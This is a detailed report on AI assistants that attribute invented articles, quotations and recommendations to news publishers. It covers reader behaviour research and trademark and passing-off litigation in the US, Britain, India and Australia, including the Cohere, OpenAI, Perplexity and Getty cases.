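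A direct test would show some people an accurate summary under a newspaper's name and others an inaccurate one. Researchers would first ask participants who wrote and approved the text, then reveal the error and measure trust in the newspaper. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the fall in trust in Germany, they would need about 1,600 people in each group. They would need more groups to test corrections and labels.

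### How often people open the links

Readers can discover many false attributions by opening the cited page, but they rarely do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

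At that rate, about ten of every 1,000 people who saw a summary that misquoted the BBC would open any of the summary's links. Some would open a different page, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, and others would open the BBC's page and not notice the misquotation. The estimate is rough because most of Pew's searches weren't about news and Pew recorded no more than three links from each summary.

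People report opening links far more often than Pew observed. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covered six countries, a third said they consistently clicked the source links in AI answers, while 28% rarely or never did. If a third of people opened a link even half the time, the overall rate would be at least 16%. The two studies covered different countries and counted different things, but people probably also exaggerate how often they open links.

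Questions about particular products give similar results. In Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which answers in a chat. These figures reflect stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

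People who use chatbots for news may be more careful than people making an ordinary search. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4%, nearly half of those users, always or often clicked through to the original source. The institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. Among chatbot users who clicked, 44% wanted to verify facts and 43% wanted to check the source, according to The Decoder. These readers are the most likely to find a false attribution and the best placed to see that the newspaper was not at fault.

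The Decoder notes that Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can check the sources behind false AI-generated claims. People can check a source when the link works and leads to the right page, but Pew's data suggest that very few will do so.

### Can readers tell that software wrote it?

Readers might excuse a newspaper if they could recognize machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on whether a person or a machine had written short news pieces. Participants gave machine-written and human-written pieces almost the same average score.

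This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the pieces were machine-written, so if the judgements were split the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing. The study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell human from machine writing. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and newer ones may write more convincingly.

Recognizing machine-written text wouldn't prevent most false attributions. ChatGPT's users know that software wrote the answer, but they don't know whether the Guardian published the article it cites. Detection matters more when a fabricated quotation appears on a website that looks like ordinary journalism, as with the quotations from invented EFF staff.

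People who suspect that a machine wrote something don't necessarily doubt it. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read dialogues about health, all AI-generated. Those who correctly identified AI as the author found the dialogues about as credible as the other participants did.

Explicit labels seem to make people more sceptical. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate than human-written ones, even when they were true. The researchers thought people took the label to mean that AI had produced everything without human supervision. A label beside a newspaper's name could therefore backfire if readers concluded that the paper had left its reporting to AI.

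Many people don't notice, or don't encounter, labels saying that AI made something. In a survey of nine countries, an average of 24% of respondents had seen such a label in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

### The case that readers already discount AI's errors

People who know that assistants make mistakes may treat "according to the BBC" as the assistant's claim and blame the assistant if it is false. The Northwestern interviews partly support this. All 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a publisher, but the researcher Nick Hagar told CJR that they knew the answers were imperfect and accepted this for convenience. They still relied on established outlets for important stories.

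Surveys also find that few people trust AI assistants. In a Reuters Institute survey, 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. In the UK, 6% said they trusted AI answers, according to Press Gazette. If so few people believe an assistant, its mistakes may do little harm to the outlets it names.

But most people who distrust chatbots don't use them. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The EBU and BBC reported that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. People may trust an assistant to summarize an article correctly even if they wouldn't choose it as a source of news, and that trust makes a distorted summary believable.

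People who are generally cautious about AI can also lose that caution when an answer cites a familiar name. Some interviewees who knew that AI made mistakes still took CNN's name as a reason to believe an answer. Caution about assistants helps least when the product doesn't look like one. Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione looked like any other BBC notification, so even a reader who distrusted chatbots had little reason to doubt it.

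## Can a publisher win a false-endorsement claim in the United States?

A publisher has a reasonable chance of winning when an AI product writes whole articles under the publisher's name, although no publisher in the leading cases has yet won such a claim. Those cases are before the federal trial court in Manhattan, whose judges have so far decided only which claims may go ahead. A claim over a passing false attribution, such as "according to the *Harwick Courier*", is harder to win, and a correct citation is lawful.

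### What the publisher has to prove

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that shows buyers whose product they are getting. A publisher has three possible claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, when an assistant falsely names it as the publisher of something.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark infringement, section 32(1) | Owner of a registered mark | Use of the mark in commerce without consent, and likely confusion |
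| False designation of origin or false endorsement, section 43(a) | Owner of a mark, registered or not | Use of the mark in commerce without consent, and likely confusion |
| Dilution, section 43(c) | Owner of a famous mark | Use of the mark in commerce after it became famous, and likely harm to its distinctiveness or reputation |

Judge Colleen McMahon explained in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025), her ruling in the publishers' case against Cohere, that the same test applies to trademark infringement and section 43(a) claims. Section 43(a) covers confusion about who made a product and about who sponsors or approves of it. Putting the *Courier*'s name on a made-up article would be a false designation of origin, while calling the *Courier* "our news partner" when it isn't would be a false endorsement.

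To prove use in commerce, a publisher has to connect its mark to the AI company's sales, not just show that the company sells AI. Courts in New York ask whether the defendant displayed the mark to consumers in connection with a commercial transaction. That connection is harder to show for a chatbot answer because users don't buy answers individually, and many pay nothing.

The same courts judge confusion using eight factors from *Polaroid v. Polarad*, a 1961 dispute between two companies with similar names. The factors are the strength of the mark, the similarity of the two marks, the closeness of the products, the chance that the mark's owner will enter the defendant's market, any actual confusion, the defendant's good faith, the quality of the defendant's product and the sophistication of the buyers. No single factor is decisive. The publisher needs to show that an appreciable number of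 ordinary, reasonably careful buyers are likely to be confused, but not that the defendant intended to confuse them.

The confusion also has to be about the defendant's own product. Suppose an assistant writes, "The *Harwick Courier* reported that inspectors had found asbestos in the pool." A reader may know that the assistant wrote this sentence and be wrong only in believing that the *Courier* published such a report. The *Courier* would argue that the reader is confused about where the information came from. The developer would reply that the reader knows whose product it is. That reply would be much weaker if the assistant had produced a full article with the *Courier*'s name at the top.

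A dilution claim doesn't require confusion, but only the owner of a mark that the general American public widely recognizes can bring one. Dilution can occur by blurring, which makes a famous name less distinctive, as a brand of Buick aspirin would, or by tarnishment, which harms the name's reputation, for example by linking it to shoddy goods. The statute exempts fair use, news reporting and commentary, and noncommercial use.

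### When naming someone else is lawful

Trademark owners can't stop people from referring to them. The jeweller Tiffany lost a case against eBay in 2010 because eBay had used its name to describe genuine Tiffany goods for sale on the site. Lawyers call this nominative fair use. The federal appeals court that covers New York adds three questions to the eight *Polaroid* factors in such cases:

1. Did the defendant need the mark to identify the owner's product?
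2. Did the defendant use only as much of the mark as it needed?
3. Did the defendant do anything to suggest that the owner sponsored or endorsed it?

A false-endorsement claim over an accurate citation would clearly fail. An assistant has to name the *Courier* to credit it for its story about the pool, and giving credit doesn't suggest that the *Courier* approves of the assistant.

The Supreme Court set another limit in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had released a video series about the Second World War under its own name. Almost all of the footage had been produced for Fox and was no longer under copyright, and Dastar didn't credit Fox. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *Weaponizing Trademark Law When Copyright Won't Work* explains, the Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods, in this case the video cassettes, not the creator of their content.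 Fox therefore had no claim under section 43(a).

Dastar had presented someone else's work as its own, which lawyers call reverse passing off. False attribution is ordinary passing off, because the assistant presents its own text as someone else's. An AI company could still cite *Dastar* to argue that it is the true and obvious producer of every answer, so a reader who is wrong about who wrote the content isn't wrong about its "origin". But section 43(a) also covers sponsorship and approval, which *Dastar*'s definition of origin doesn't affect.

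### Cohere's invented articles

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells a family of language models called Command, mainly to businesses. The fourteen publishers suing it include Condé Nast, the *Los Angeles Times*, Politico and the Guardian, which had been dealing with invented references since 2023. Much of their complaint is about copying, and they allege that Command reproduced their articles when its search function was on. In their trademark claims, they allege that when search was off and a user asked for a particular article, Command would often make up the whole text and present it under the publisher's name.

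Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims. To rule on such a motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would plausibly support a claim. Cohere first argued that it hadn't used the publishers' marks in commerce, because its customers pay for access to the model regardless of what it writes, and each answer goes to one user.

McMahon disagreed. Cohere offers a free trial to win paying customers, and the publishers alleged that trial users see the publishers' marks. She found this enough to connect the marks to a commercial transaction. She also accepted that readers who trust an invented article may not visit the publisher's site. Some of the allegations she cited on this point concern copies of real paywalled articles, which are weaker support for a claim about invented ones.

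Cohere also relied on *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU*, a 2005 case about pop-up advertising. WhenU won because it never displayed 1-800 Contacts' trademarks, whereas Command allegedly displays the publishers' names to its users.

Cohere objected that the publishers had not identified any real customer who might have been confused. McMahon held that they didn't have to at this stage and could rely on answers their own investigators had obtained. She didn't need to go through the *Polaroid* factors, because the marks were identical. In any case, she found confusion plausible, since users can't readily tell that an article is invented. The publishers have also publicly licensed their work to other AI companies, so a user could reasonably assume that Cohere had a licence too.

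The deals publishers sign help them prove confusion, but also mean that more readers are likely to be misled.

Cohere's third argument was that its use of the names was nominative fair use, because it had used them only to identify the article the user had asked for. The publishers replied that this reasoning would let anyone sell handbags as Chanel's even if Chanel hadn't made them. McMahon agreed that fair use doesn't allow a company to falsely attribute its own goods to someone else. She doubted that the defence applied, but left the question for later because it depends on evidence.

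Cohere's last argument was that trademark law shouldn't apply to "communicative products" such as Command's answers. McMahon read *Dastar* as barring only claims of reverse passing off and called the publishers' complaint "a classic passing-off claim". She discussed *Dastar* in a single paragraph, and an appeals court might examine the point more closely.

McMahon denied Cohere's motion in full on 13 November 2025. Thompson Coburn considers the trademark ruling the most novel aspect of the case. The ruling doesn't establish that Cohere did anything wrong, because nobody had yet tested the publishers' allegations.

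At trial, the publishers would need evidence that real customers receive invented articles and that an appreciable number are likely to believe the articles are real. A person who asks for a Guardian article and receives one under the Guardian's name has good reason to think it is real. But Cohere sells mostly to businesses, whose staff may be more careful than ordinary readers. Cohere could also try to show that few of these staff request specific articles with search switched off.

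### The dilution claims against OpenAI

Several publishers suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft claimed dilution, which does not depend on whether readers are confused. On 4 April 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025), the trial court in Manhattan, ruled on claims by newspapers including the New York *Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Denver Post* and the *Mercury News*. The newspapers alleged that the two companies had tarnished their names by using them "on lower-quality and inaccurate writing".

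In its motion, OpenAI disputed only whether the newspapers' names were famous. The newspapers answered that each had been in circulation for more than a century, that they had readers in all 50 states, and that they had won 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them. Judge Sidney Stein thought this enough to let the federal claim go ahead. He also allowed a claim under New York's dilution law, which Microsoft had attacked for regulating business in other states. He did not have to decide on either motion whether a false attribution tarnishes a newspaper's name.

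The same opinion also addressed the *New York Times*'s claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had misappropriated recommendations from Wirecutter, its product-review site. Under New York law, this kind of claim requires, among other things, that the defendant sell the publisher's work as its own. Stein dismissed the claim partly because the chatbots had credited Wirecutter by name. If Wirecutter had never made the recommendation, that credit would be the basis of a false-endorsement claim, which might succeed where the copying claim failed.

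Ziff Davis, which owns more than 45 digital publications and brands, had less success with dilution. It claimed that seven of its marks were famous. In December 2025, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) let the federal claim continue for Mashable but dismissed it for Lifehacker, CNET, ZDNET, PCMag, BabyCenter and IGN. A Delaware dilution claim also continued because OpenAI had not asked the court to dismiss it.

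The difference was largely in how Ziff Davis drafted its complaint. The statute requires the mark itself to be famous, so a website's popularity isn't enough. Ziff Davis had alleged that Mashable earned its readers and awards "under the MASHABLE Mark", but it hadn't made the equivalent allegation for the other six. It also hadn't given revenue for each publication or described how it advertised the marks. Mashable averaged 12.9 million visitors a month and the other sites ranged from 3.2 million to 23.9 million, so the claim failed for at least one site with more visitors than Mashable.

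None of these claims reached trial. In June 2026, the AI-lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Daily News plaintiffs follow New York Times' strategy* that the newspapers were asking to drop their dilution claims and some of their copyright claims. A recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, explains why they wanted to drop the copyright claims. Their reason for dropping the dilution claims is unclear. They may have doubted that they could prove fame or harm, or preferred to concentrate on copyright.

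Stein made the withdrawals official on 6 August 2026. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), he dismissed the dilution claims of the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* group, along with Ziff Davis's active dilution claims, with prejudice, so the publishers can't bring them again. Ziff Davis's claims about nine newer models, including o3 and GPT-5, had been on hold. He dismissed those without prejudice, so the company could revive them. MLex's *Ziff Davis files second amended US copyright complaint against OpenAI* (2026) reported later that month that Ziff Davis was continuing its copyright case.

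OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* presents the August orders as proof that the two cases don't "hold up under scrutiny", but doesn't mention that the publishers had dropped the claims themselves. The withdrawal leaves other publishers without a useful precedent, but it doesn't show that the claims would have failed.

### Perplexity's defence

Perplexity's assistant searches the web and links to its sources, so its case differs from Cohere's. The *New York Times* sued Perplexity for copyright and trademark violations in December 2025, and CNN did the same in May 2026. Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the *Times*'s trademark claims in April 2026 (*Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss*) and CNN's in August 2026 (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint*). No ruling on either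 motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* highlights Perplexity's argument that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts. Perplexity makes that argument against the copyright claims, but its defense against the trademark claims relies mainly on how its answers use the publishers' names.

Perplexity's best argument is that its source links merely refer to the publisher. A typical answer places a tiny "nytimes" or "cnn" after a fact, and clicking it opens the article. Perplexity couldn't cite the article without some form of the publisher's name. It uses no more of the name than it needs, and such a small link doesn't suggest that the publisher endorses the answer. Courts in New York have dismissed claims at this early stage when the defendant was only referring to the trademark's owner.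 A contrary rule would also punish the companies that credit their sources most openly.

This argument is convincing when the fact comes from the linked article, because the link then misleads nobody about the source. Perplexity says the fact did come from the article in every example the *Times* gives of an answer that displays the newspaper's name. CNN also objects to links on answers that Perplexity describes as accurate. The publishers may still have good copyright claims over such answers.

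CNN replies that its name makes readers think an answer is "factually correct, complete, and authoritative". This is partly true, since people do trust answers more when they cite outlets they trust, but most of that effect is what any honest citation is meant to achieve. CNN's argument is stronger when the answer is wrong. The *Cohere* publishers' point about Chanel handbags then applies too, because Perplexity doesn't need CNN's name to identify a CNN report that doesn't exist.

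Second, Perplexity argues that a few bad answers out of all those it produces don't show that an appreciable number of people are likely to be confused. The *Times* alleges that Perplexity "often" produces misleading content under the newspaper's marks, but Perplexity counts only two examples of made-up content in the complaint. In one, Perplexity's assistant falsely claimed that Wirecutter had praised a product. In the other, it credited *The Athletic*, the *Times*'s sports publication, with outcomes that weren't in the article it had linked to. CNN gives one example.

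The publishers can answer that users' conversations are private, so outsiders can find examples only by testing the product. McMahon accepted similar reasoning in *Cohere*. The BBC and EBU's 2025 test also suggests that Perplexity's errors aren't confined to a few answers. If a case gets past the pleadings, the court can order the developer to hand over evidence, as the court in the OpenAI litigation did with 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed. The shortage of examples is therefore a better argument for the developer at trial than at the pleading stage, provided that the publishers have at least one clear example for each mark.

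CNN's one example may not be clear enough to support its claim. When a user asked for quotations from Mikel Arteta, manager of the football club Arsenal, Perplexity's assistant produced nonsensical ones and cited CNN. Perplexity calls this a glitch and points out that the assistant also warned that the quotations "appear[ed] to be garbled or mistranscribed". The assistant added that the user shouldn't think CNN was mocking Arteta or was incompetent. If a reader saw the warning with the quotations, it would be hard to show that the answer confused them or damaged CNN's reputation.

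But the warning doesn't entirely clear CNN. The assistant attributed the problem to a "sourcing or transcription failure", which could describe a mistake by either CNN or Perplexity. A reader might conclude that CNN had published the garbled quotations but shouldn't be judged too harshly for it. Another user could also get equally bad quotations without a warning.

CNN has a different complaint about Comet Plus, a bundle of news content that Perplexity sells. When asked what Comet Plus was, the assistant listed CNN among the outlets "participating as launch partners". CNN says the answer leads customers to expect access to premium CNN content that they can't have. Perplexity argues that the answer was accurate because the companies had agreed terms for a partnership effective from 1 October 2025. The companies later ended the agreement.

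Legally, this is the clearest example of false endorsement in either case, because the answer concerns Perplexity's own product. A potential subscriber could pay for Comet Plus because CNN appeared to be part of it. But the statement was once true, so CNN would need to show that Perplexity's assistant gave the answer after the partnership had ended, and that readers would take it to describe the current service. Readers would probably take "participating" that way, but "launch partners" could refer to the past.

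Perplexity also tries to distinguish *Cohere* by arguing that the *Times* hasn't shown that its trademarks appeared in any Perplexity advertisement. This distinction seems weak, because McMahon relied on names that appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers, and Perplexity also offers a free service and paid plans. The *Times* alleges that Perplexity uses high-quality news in its answers to encourage people to pay. If the court accepts this allegation, the connection to a sale is much the same as in *Cohere*.

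Perplexity is probably right that the publishers have asserted too many trademarks. The *Times* listed registrations covering umbrellas and tote bags, and CNN included CNN Sans, the name of a font. Removing these would narrow the lawsuits without affecting the claims about false answers.

Two other lawsuits raise the same issue. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024, partly over invented content attributed to them. In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss that case or move it to California. The ruling concerned where to hear the case and did not address the trademark claims. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued OpenAI in March 2026 over similar claims about invented content.

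### A recommendation that Wirecutter never made

The false claim that Wirecutter had praised a product is a useful test because such praise would be an endorsement in the everyday sense. Whether the claim is also a false endorsement under section 43(a) depends on several separate questions.

Wirecutter must own the mark. The parent company of the *Times* originally sued over the Wirecutter name without owning it. After Perplexity pointed this out, the *Times* added Wirecutter, Inc. as a plaintiff in March 2026.

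The recommendation must also be a use in commerce. Wirecutter has a good argument here if the court follows *Cohere*, because shopping advice helps attract people to Perplexity's service. Wirecutter's argument would be stronger if Perplexity earned money from the product's sale, but neither side's argument depends on that.

The next question is confusion. The table applies the *Polaroid* factors on the assumption that the answer named Wirecutter plainly and gave no warning.

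| Factor | The Wirecutter recommendation | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | Shoppers know Wirecutter for product reviews | Wirecutter |
| Similarity of the marks | Perplexity used the same name | Wirecutter |
| Closeness of the products | Both help people decide what to buy | Wirecutter |
| Chance of Wirecutter entering Perplexity's market | The two already overlap | Neither |
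| Actual confusion | Wirecutter would need evidence from real shoppers | Perplexity, until Wirecutter finds some |
| Good faith | An error by the model doesn't show an intention to deceive | Perplexity |
| Quality of the defendant's product | No testing lies behind a made-up recommendation | Wirecutter |
| Sophistication of the buyers | Many people want a quick answer, and few open the links | Wirecutter |

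Most of the factors favour Wirecutter, but they don't settle what shoppers are confused about. Wirecutter appeared to endorse the product, which another company presumably made, rather than Perplexity itself. A false-endorsement claim would be straightforward against a maker that put "Recommended by Wirecutter" on the box. Against Perplexity, Wirecutter has to argue that the recommendation itself is the product, and that shoppers wrongly think it came from Wirecutter. This argument is reasonable, because Wirecutter produces recommendations, but it would take the law a step further than *Cohere*, which concerned complete articles.

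Nominative fair use depends on whether a real review exists. If Wirecutter never reviewed the product, Perplexity had nothing to refer to, and the defence should fail for the same reason that McMahon doubted it in *Cohere*. If Wirecutter had reviewed the product and disliked it, Perplexity would have needed the name to report the review, and its mistake would be in the summary. It would be odd to call it trademark infringement if a rival newspaper misreported a Wirecutter review, and a court may not want a stricter rule for software. Trademark law therefore reaches distorted summaries less easily than wholly invented content, although both may mislead a reader equally.

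*Dastar* should not defeat the claim, especially if Wirecutter relies on the parts of section 43(a) that cover sponsorship and approval.

A dilution claim would avoid the argument about confusion, but Wirecutter would have to be famous. Perplexity argues that only household names such as Nike and Coca-Cola qualify, and that Wirecutter is at most well known among people who read product reviews. The *Times* points to the site's 3.3 million email subscribers, who amount to about 1% of the US population. Stein allowed dilution claims over Mashable and the *Mercury News* to go ahead, though neither is as well known as Nike. But a different judge is hearing the Perplexity case and doesn't have to follow him. Even if that judge lets the claim go ahead, the *Times* would eventually have to prove that Wirecutter is famous, probably with a national survey.

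Wirecutter would also have to show likely damage to its reputation. An invented recommendation for a dangerous heater could clearly cause some, because buyers might conclude that Wirecutter's testing was careless, but one for a good kettle might cause none. Perplexity could also invoke the exemptions for fair use and news reporting, though an invented product recommendation fits neither very well.

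The section 43(a) claim is therefore the better of the two, and it has a fair chance of surviving the motion to dismiss if Wirecutter never reviewed the product. To win at trial, Wirecutter would need evidence beyond its own example. It could run an experiment in which some shoppers see the false recommendation and others see the same advice without Wirecutter's name, then ask both groups who made the recommendation. Perplexity's records could show how many customers had received similar answers.

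## Would the law of passing off cover it in Britain, India and Australia?

Passing off probably covers a complete article or interview that an AI assistant invents and presents as a real publisher's work. But no court in Britain, India or Australia appears to have decided a passing-off claim over text written by a language model. The nearest British case concerned images, and the judge decided it without ruling on passing off. An Indian news agency has complained about an invented interview, but the court in Delhi has so far ruled only on copyright. Any answer therefore has to rely on older cases, mostly about ordinary products and advertising.

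Passing off is part of the common law, which judges develop case by case, and it protects names that aren't registered as trademarks. This would help a small newspaper like the fictional *Harwick Courier*, which may never have registered its name and isn't famous enough for an American dilution claim.

### Lemon juice and the three elements

The usual statement of the law comes from *Reckitt & Colman v Borden* (1990), known as the Jif Lemon case. Reckitt & Colman had sold Jif lemon juice in yellow plastic lemons since the 1950s, and its rival Borden wanted to sell juice in similar ones. In the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Oliver set out what a claimant has to prove:

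1. **Goodwill.** The claimant's goods or services have a reputation with the public, who recognize them by a name, packaging or some other sign.
2. **Misrepresentation.** The defendant leads the public to believe that its goods or services are the claimant's, or is likely to. It need not do so intentionally.
3. **Damage.** The claimant suffers damage because of that mistaken belief, or is likely to.

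Borden's lemons had a different label, but many shoppers recognized Jif by the plastic lemon and paid little attention to labels. The House of Lords ruled against Borden even though a careful shopper could have told the two products apart. A developer who argued that users can check an answer by opening its links would face the same difficulty, since Pew's browsing data suggest that very few do.

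Indian courts use much the same three elements, which the country's Supreme Court listed in *Laxmikant Patel v Chetanbhai Shah* (2002). The countries differ mainly on goodwill. To sue in Britain, a claimant needs customers there, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that people in Britain who watched a Hong Kong broadcaster's programmes free online didn't count as customers. A foreign newspaper whose British readers pay nothing might have a similar problem. Australian courts accept a reputation among Australians, even if the claimant does no business in the country.

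The claimant doesn't have to be a business in the ordinary sense. In *Burge v Haycock* (2001), the Countryside Alliance, a British campaign group, won an order against a man who had stood for election under its name. A lifesaving charity could therefore sue over a recommendation of an inflatable armband falsely attributed to it, if it could prove the other two elements.

### A racing driver's false endorsement

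Lord Oliver's wording fits a company that sells its own juice as Jif. It fits less well when a company falsely suggests that someone else endorses its product. *Irvine v Talksport* (2002) was such a case. A radio station had sent about 1,000 potential advertisers a brochure with a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine. The station had altered the photograph to replace the mobile phone he was holding with a radio marked "Talk Radio". People might have thought that Irvine endorsed the station, though nobody would have thought that he ran it.

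Mr Justice Laddie held that this was passing off. Irvine had to show that he had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time, and that a "not insignificant" section of his market would take the brochure to mean he had endorsed the station. The Court of Appeal later raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least he would have charged for an endorsement. An Australian court had reached a similar result in *Henderson v Radio Corporation* (1960), after a record company put a photograph of two professional dancers on an album cover without asking them.

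If an assistant wrote "the *Harwick Courier*, our news partner", the *Courier*'s claim would closely resemble Irvine's, because the false message would promote the assistant's own service. A claim over an invented recommendation for another company's armband would be harder, because the company behind the assistant isn't selling the armband. Wirecutter's American claim against Perplexity is difficult for the same reason.

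### When a disclaimer fails

Alan Clark was a Conservative politician who had published famously indiscreet diaries. In 1997 the London *Evening Standard* ran a weekly spoof called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", later renamed "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", with Clark's photograph at the top. In the introduction, the newspaper explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining what Clark might write.

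In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), Mr Justice Lightman held that this explanation was not enough. He found that the title and photograph strongly suggested that Clark was the author, and that a substantial number of readers would miss the correction in smaller print because people often skim newspapers. The *Standard* could still parody Clark as long as it made the real authorship clear.

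Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. In one respect this is weaker than the *Standard*'s introduction, from which careful readers could at least learn the truth about the column. Someone who reads "The *Harwick Courier* reported on 3 March that inspectors had found asbestos" above a general notice has no particular reason to doubt that sentence. The warning that Perplexity's assistant attached to some garbled CNN quotations was much more useful, because it identified which words were unreliable.

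Developers could still argue, as they could in the United States, that users know they are reading the assistant's words. That defence is reasonable when the assistant only includes a brief "according to", but weak when it produces a whole article under the *Courier*'s name.

A publisher can also sue when readers know someone else wrote the material but assume the publisher approved it. In *Associated Newspapers v Insert Media* (1991), a company arranged for newsagents to slip advertising leaflets into newspapers without the publisher's permission. The Court of Appeal held that this was passing off, because many readers would think the publisher had accepted the advertisements and would blame it if they were bad. Apple's false alerts in 2024 and 2025 similarly appeared in a space that readers associated with the BBC. The BBC complained to Apple but did not sue.

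Clark also won a claim under section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which gives a person the right not to be falsely named as the author of a work. The right lasts until 20 years after the person's death, which suggests that Parliament was thinking of human authors. The Guardian therefore probably couldn't use it, but one of its journalists might if ChatGPT wrote an entire article under the journalist's name. A reference to a nonexistent article would be a weaker basis for a claim, because section 84 requires a work and none exists.

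### Who makes the misrepresentation when a user asks the question?

In all of these cases, the defendant's staff chose the misleading words, pictures or packaging, whereas a chatbot produces an answer only because a user asked for it, and no employee chooses that answer.

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What did the *Courier* say about asbestos in the pool?" and it invents a report. The user hasn't misrepresented anything and is the person misled. The model can't be legally responsible because it isn't a person or a company. The obvious candidate is the company that provides the assistant, since it delivered the false report as part of its service. The company didn't know the report was false, but passing off doesn't require intent.

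Passing off can occur even when the customer is the one who names the brand. If a customer in a bar asks for a particular brand of cola and the bar serves a different one without saying so, the bar has made the misrepresentation. Courts have treated this kind of substitution as passing off for more than a century. A user who asks for a *Courier* article and gets an invented one is in much the same position, which weakens any argument by the company that the user brought up the *Courier*'s name.

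If the user knows that the article is fake and posts it online as real, it is the user who makes the misrepresentation, and the *Courier* would have to argue that the company had supplied the means. The leading case on this is *British Telecommunications v One in a Million* (1998). Two dealers had registered internet addresses such as marksandspencer.com and tried to profit by selling them to the companies concerned or to others. They hadn't used the addresses to sell anything, so they argued that they hadn't passed anything off.

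The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Aldous said that a court can act against someone who equips others with an "instrument of fraud", and that a name is one if any realistic use of it would result in passing off. If the name could also be used honestly, the court looks at the surrounding circumstances, including what the defendant intended. The Court of Appeal also held that just registering marksandspencer.com made a false representation, because anyone who looked up the address would think its owner was connected with Marks & Spencer.

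A general-purpose language model is not an instrument of fraud in this sense, because nearly everything people do with it is honest. A finished *Courier* front page about a fictional asbestos scandal comes much closer, although it could be a joke or a film prop. The *Courier* would have a better case against a company that advertised a tool for making convincing fake newspapers. *One in a Million* is therefore more useful against deliberate impersonation than against hallucination, because when a model hallucinates, the company usually hasn't equipped anyone dishonest.

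Developers may prefer to rely on *Google v ACCC* (2013), in which the High Court of Australia considered false messages shown in response to users' searches. Someone who searched Google for the travel agency Harvey World Travel could see an advertisement that had that name as its headline but linked to the website of a competitor, STA Travel. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Google over this and similar advertisements under a statute that banned misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, not for passing off.

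The regulator won in a lower appeal court, which treated the advertisements as Google's own response to the user's search. The High Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the advertisers had determined the content, and that ordinary users would understand that Google was passing on an advertiser's message without adopting it. This applied even where Google's software inserted the user's search terms into the headline, because the advertiser had chosen that feature.

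The ruling helps a developer whose assistant accurately reports what a website claims. It helps much less with an invented report, because no outside author, such as an advertiser, supplied the words. A developer could argue that its staff didn't choose them either, and the case doesn't directly decide who is responsible for a statement that no human wrote. But if a company's product delivered the statement to its customer, a court is unlikely to conclude that nobody made it.

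| What happens | Who is misled | Who probably makes the misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks what the *Courier* reported, and the assistant invents an article | The user | The company providing the assistant |
| A user requests a fake *Courier* front page and posts it as real | People who see the post | The user, though the company may also be liable if it supplied an instrument of fraud |
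| An assistant names a website and accurately repeats its false claim about what the *Courier* reported | The assistant's user | The website |

Publishers in Australia could use section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law as well as passing off. Section 18 covers misleading conduct in trade, and a claimant who wants only an injunction doesn't have to prove goodwill or damage.

### Getty's watermarks

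A British court has considered who is responsible when a model's output contains another company's trademark. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. It sometimes reproduced the watermarks that Getty Images puts on preview copies of the photographs it licenses. Getty sued Stability for trademark infringement, passing off and copying. Appleyard Lees' *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes Getty's argument that the watermarks falsely implied affiliation or endorsement.

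On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith upheld part of Getty's trademark claim in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the infringements were limited to specific watermarks generated by early versions of Stability AI's model. They fell under two parts of the Trade Marks Act 1994, one covering identical marks on identical goods or services and the other similar marks that are likely to confuse people. Getty lost its claim under a third part, which protects the reputation of well-known marks.

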